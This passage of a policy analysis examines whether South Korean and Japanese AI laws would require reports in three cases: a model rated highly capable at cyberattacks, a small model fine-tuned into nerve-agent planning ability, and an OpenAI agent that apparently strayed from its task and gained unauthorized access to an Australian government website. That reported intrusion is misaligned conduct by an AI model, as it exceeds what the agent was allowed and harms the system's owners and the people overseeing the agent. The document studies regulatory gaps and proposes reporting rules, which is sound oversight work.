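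Crossing the threshold has no legal effect in either country, because OpenAI wrote the scale and can change it. South Korea's safety duty applies if the model meets three conditions. Astra probably meets the compute condition if the outside estimate for the older Grok 4 is roughly right. It would be hard to argue that a company's newest flagship isn't state of the art. An ability to attack critical systems seems to meet the third condition, a risk of broad and serious effects, unless MSIT reserves that condition for superintelligence.

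In January 2026, SBS reported that ministry officials would consider an AI's design goals, along with its compute and risk. Design goals would be a poor reason to exclude a model, because many dangerous abilities are unintended. OpenAI, for example, could say that it designed Astra for general work and not for attacking power stations.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. OpenAI says the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but the Korean rules don't make clear whether a developer should judge a model's risk before or after adding such protections. If it judges the risk afterwards, a company could conclude that its safeguards take the model outside the safety duty, and that it needn't tell the ministry about the danger or the safeguards. This would be circular, because the duty includes reducing risk. It makes more sense to judge the model without its safeguards, especially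 when some testers will use it with fewer restrictions.

### Can the Korean duty begin before release?

Even a model that meets all three conditions may not trigger the duty before it is released. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the Act defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI. A laboratory that has never offered a product doesn't fit this definition, whatever its tests have found. OpenAI fits it because it already provides ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has any duties for a model it hasn't yet provided.

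There are two arguments that the safety duty applies to internal models. First, the duty covers an AI system's whole life cycle, including development. Second, the Act's transparency rules exempt AI that a company uses only for its own internal business, but Shin & Kim list no such exception to the safety duty, which suggests that the government did not intend to leave internal models out.

The arguments against an early start are somewhat stronger. A model in testing may not count as "operated", and it doesn't yet affect anyone in South Korea. An early start would also be odd because OpenAI would have to report a finding about an unreleased model, while a new laboratory with an identical model and no products would not.

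The duty therefore probably begins when the developer first offers the model in South Korea, and from then on it covers the earlier tests too. The International Trade Administration advises US companies to assess their compliance before they launch there. This is sensible on either reading, but it doesn't mean a company has to file anything by launch day.

If any of the organisations that received Astra on 3 September was in South Korea, the duty would have begun that day, two days after the announcement. OpenAI would still have had no known deadline. MSIT has also suspended ordinary investigations until at least 22 January 2027, so the company could have waited for months without risking a fine.

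### What Japan could ask about Astra

Japan's duty to cooperate can apply before release, but it would not have required OpenAI to do anything until an official asked a question. OpenAI would have faced no penalty for a vague answer.

An official who asked could rely on the Act's basic principles, because businesses must cooperate in accordance with them. In Japanese Law Translation's version, Article 3 calls AI an important technology "from the perspective of national security" and requires measures to ensure transparency in research and development. These principles are too general to entitle the government to any particular document, but they would make it awkward for a company to claim that the government had no legitimate interest in its hacking tests.

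Officials in both countries could read about Astra's rating in the news on 1 September, so they knew whom to ask. But an announcement can leave out which programs the model attacked, how often it succeeded and how much help it had. If a company did not publish its model's rating, they would probably depend on another government to tell them.

The software flaws that a model finds could also hint at how powerful it is. In February 2026, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee published *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵*, a plan for a national scheme in which outside security researchers report software flaws so that someone can fix them before attackers use them. Japan has had such a scheme since 2004. A developer with a model like Astra could report hundreds of flaws this way. Officials might guess from the number that a powerful model was involved, but each report only needs to describe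 the flaw.

### The smallest change that would bring in the result

South Korea could change the outcome by adding one sentence to the Notice, requiring the developer of a covered model to submit its results by the day it first offers the model in the country. MSIT could probably do this without new legislation from the National Assembly. The ministry would then have received OpenAI's results by 3 September, if Astra met the conditions and OpenAI provided it to a South Korean customer that day.

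The main drawback is that some companies would launch later in South Korea than elsewhere. MSIT would also have to store documents that hackers would want to read. A deadline a week or two before launch would give officials time to ask questions, but it would delay more products and make it easier for a company to argue that the duty hadn't yet begun.

Japan could send the largest developers a standing request to tell the Cabinet Office within, say, five days when a model reaches the top level of their own danger scales. This wouldn't need a new law, and a few officials could manage the replies. But it would depend on scales that companies write themselves. A developer could avoid the request by raising its threshold or by having no scale at all, so the companies with the most careful policies would report the most. A short government list of test results that should prompt a report would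 avoid this problem, though the Japanese AISI would have to keep the list up to date.

### An AI agent enters a government website

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to ZDNet Korea, Australia has since planned a law that would require independent evaluations as well as incident reports and would create a dedicated regulator, but the government hasn't yet decided when the law would start or exactly which companies it would cover.

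If the agent had entered a South Korean ministry's website on the same dates, and the draft Notice had been in force, OpenAI would have had 24 hours from becoming aware of the incident to make its first report. If it became aware on 1 August, the three reports would have been due by 2, 9 and 17 August. If it became aware on 31 August, they would have been due by 1, 8 and 16 September. Telling the government on 10 September would therefore have been 9 to 39 days too late for the first deadline.

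The deadline would have dealt with only the smaller part of the delay, because it starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. Depending on which day in August OpenAI discovered the access, it took 44 to 74 days to discover it and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The safety duty's requirement to monitor for incidents might shorten the first period, because MSIT could ask why a company took more than six weeks to notice what its own agent had done.

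OpenAI probably would not have had to report the event. The model behind the agent would have to meet the three conditions for the safety duty, and the event would have to be a safety incident, which depends on what the agent reached. If it read citizens' tax records, it arguably violated their basic right to privacy. If it got past a login page and found only old press releases, it is hard to see whose rights it violated or how it seriously harmed public safety.

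Another problem arises if OpenAI ran the agent abroad, because the Act covers foreign conduct only if it affects the South Korean market or users there. A hacked ministry is neither a market nor, in the ordinary sense, a user of the agent. MSIT could reply that the same model is sold in South Korea, but that would be less convincing if the agent was an unreleased version that strayed from its task during training. The wording could therefore have the strange result that the Act applies to a foreign company's chatbot but not to a break-in by its agent.

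### Would ordinary cyber-incident laws have produced a report?

Both countries already require reports of some cyberattacks, but mostly from the victim. A South Korean ministry that discovers an intrusion tells the National Intelligence Service, which is responsible for the security of government networks. If someone has illegally obtained personal data through outside access, the ministry also has 72 hours to tell the Personal Information Protection Commission. A private online service has 24 hours to report an intrusion to MSIT or the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

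On the usual reading, none of these rules would have required OpenAI to report the attack, because the agent attacked someone else's system. OpenAI is also an online service provider, and an official reading the rule for such providers broadly might argue that it had to report the intrusion once it learned of it. But OpenAI could object with good reason, because the rule is meant for companies that have been hacked.

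The ministry can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Australia's government said it heard about the access from OpenAI, so its own security staff had probably missed it or hadn't worked out who was responsible. South Korea has had a similar experience. The 국가인공지능전략위원회 roadmap mentions a breach of the government's administrative network, which the interior ministry acknowledged in October 2025. The National Intelligence Service said the intruders had had access for almost three years.

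Reports from victims would also reveal little about AI. South Korea recorded 2,383 cyber incidents in 2025, up from 1,887 the year before. A victim usually sees a stolen password or a strange connection, and neither shows whether a person or an AI agent was behind it. Even a prompt report to the National Intelligence Service might therefore have described an ordinary hack.

South Korea is tightening these rules, though mainly for other kinds of attack. On 9 July 2026, MSIT proposed a decree that would require online services to tell their users when a cyber incident disrupts a service for two hours or more (안, 2026, *침해사고로 2시간 넘게 서비스 멈추면 이용자 통지해야⋯과기부 입법예고*). This requirement would not cover an agent that quietly reads files, because that causes no disruption. The decree would also specify which companies must write an incident manual and submit it to the ministry, and would let the minister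 check how they use it. If large AI developers were among them, MSIT could ask them to include a procedure for attacks by their own agents.

In Japan, a hacked ministry reports to the National Cybersecurity Office under the government's common security standards. It may also have to report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. One trigger for that second report is that someone may have caused the leak for a wrongful purpose, which fits a human hacker better than an AI agent that went beyond its instructions. A leak of sensitive data, or of data on enough people, must be reported whatever the purpose.

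In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed another cyber law, which requires operators of essential infrastructure, such as power companies and railways, to report intrusions, so the duty again falls on the victim. As in South Korea, OpenAI could have told the Japanese government voluntarily, but these laws wouldn't have given it a deadline.

The AI Promotion Act would have been more useful after the government found out. An agent that read people's records would fit Article 16's case-analysis clause much better than a test result. Officials could then have asked OpenAI for the agent's logs and instructions, though the company could have chosen which logs to send.

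### A rule for agents that break in

The smallest useful change in South Korea would be to expand the Notice's definition of a safety incident to include any unauthorized entry by a covered AI system into someone else's computer system, without requiring proof of harm to a basic right. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to tell MSIT by 1 September at the latest if the Act covered the agent.

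Some of the extra reports would be trivial. Agents visit huge numbers of websites, and one may follow a link to a page that the owner forgot to lock. MSIT could limit the rule to cases where the agent got around a password or another barrier. The rule would still apply only to models that meet the three conditions, so an agent running on a smaller model could break into the same website without triggering a report.

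Neither this change nor a shorter deadline would have helped before August. To help that early, MSIT would need to require developers to keep records of what their agents do online and to check them regularly, perhaps every week. This would cost more, because a large developer may run many thousands of agents and someone has to investigate the alarms. The cost would probably be justified for agents with open access to the internet, since the developer has the best record of what they did.

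Japan could amend its guidelines to ask developers to notify the National Cybersecurity Office within 72 hours of learning that an agent has entered a Japanese government system. This would take almost no effort, but a company could ignore the request. A binding deadline would need legislation. The bill for 2027 could set one if the "serious incidents" it covers clearly included break-ins that hurt nobody.

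### A small model learns a dangerous skill

Suppose a developer in Seoul trains a model with 2×10^24 FLOP, 2% of South Korea's threshold. The developer later uses another 2% of that compute to train the model on chemistry problems so that it can help design pesticides. Testers then find that the model can also plan the production of a nerve agent and correct the mistakes of people with little training.

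The developer has no duty to report this. The draft Notice would count the extra training, but the model would still need about 49 times as much compute to reach the threshold. The danger to human life is relevant to the third condition, but that makes no difference when the model fails the first.

The rules on high-impact AI don't require a report either, because designing pesticides isn't on the Act's list of high-impact uses. A hospital might use the same model to suggest drug doses, but that use might not count as high-impact if doctors made the final decisions. An MSIT official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that hiring software isn't high-impact if the personnel department makes the final decision. Even if the hospital's use did count, nobody would have to file the chemistry results.

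If the developer were in Tokyo, the answer would be much the same until the government sent a survey asking about dangerous chemical skills. A company would have to cooperate with the survey. A university has a weaker duty, and Article 6 also requires the government to respect the independence of university researchers. A professor who thought the survey intrusive would therefore have stronger grounds than a company for giving a limited reply.

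### Who else might discover the skill

The Korean AISI has a fair chance of finding the skill if the model belongs to the government's domestic model project, because the institute has already evaluated models in that project. But it might have tested the model before the chemistry training, when the skill was not yet there to find, and someone would then have to tell it to test again. If the developer let anyone download the model, the institute could test it without permission, but by then criminals could download it too.

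Private testers might find it too. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* describes a visit to Selectstar, a South Korean firm that runs tailored tests and simulated attacks on AI services that companies use. A tester hired to check a farming assistant might notice that it gives too much information about nerve agents. But the AI Basic Act's duties fall on companies that provide AI, so the tester would report to its client, and a confidentiality clause might stop it from telling anyone else.

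MSIT also has less coercive ways to get information. The contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows Article 38 covers surveys and statistics, and Article 30 covers support for safety testing and certification. The ministry could survey smaller developers about dangerous skills, much as Japan could. A developer might also reveal the chemistry result when applying for a safety certificate, but it would have an obvious reason to delay applying.

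An employee could warn the government, but would be taking a risk. ZDNet Korea notes that California protects employees who report dangers they find inside AI companies. South Korea and Japan have general whistleblower laws, but these mostly cover reports of breaches of particular laws. The developer in this case has no reporting duties, so it hasn't breached any. Japan's whistleblower law is harder still to use here because it covers offences and other breaches that carry penalties, and the AI Promotion Act has no penalties.

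### Attaching a reporting duty to public money

For many small developers, the easiest change would be adding a clause to the contracts through which they receive public money or computing power. The clause could list a few dangerous skills, require new tests after any major additional training, and give the developer a week to report a positive result to the national AI safety institute. South Korea could use it in the home-grown model project. Japan could use it when it shares public computing facilities, which Article 12 of its Act requires the government to expand.

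Neither country would have to amend its AI law, and either government could stop paying a developer that broke its promise. The institutes would need a few more specialists to write the list and read the reports. Developers would have to pay for more tests, which could burden a university team, so the government should probably cover that cost. Some companies might prefer private funding to avoid the clause.

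A developer without public support would still have no duty to report. To cover that developer, South Korea could cut the compute threshold to 2×10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the present figure, but every developer above the new threshold would have to work out whether its model met the other two conditions. The lower threshold would also miss the next dangerous model if it were trained with 10^24 FLOP. A duty based on the test result would suit this case much better, but the National Assembly would have to change Article 32, which is built around compute. Such a duty would also have to require a minimum set of tests, and those tests would be by far the largest cost for a small developer.
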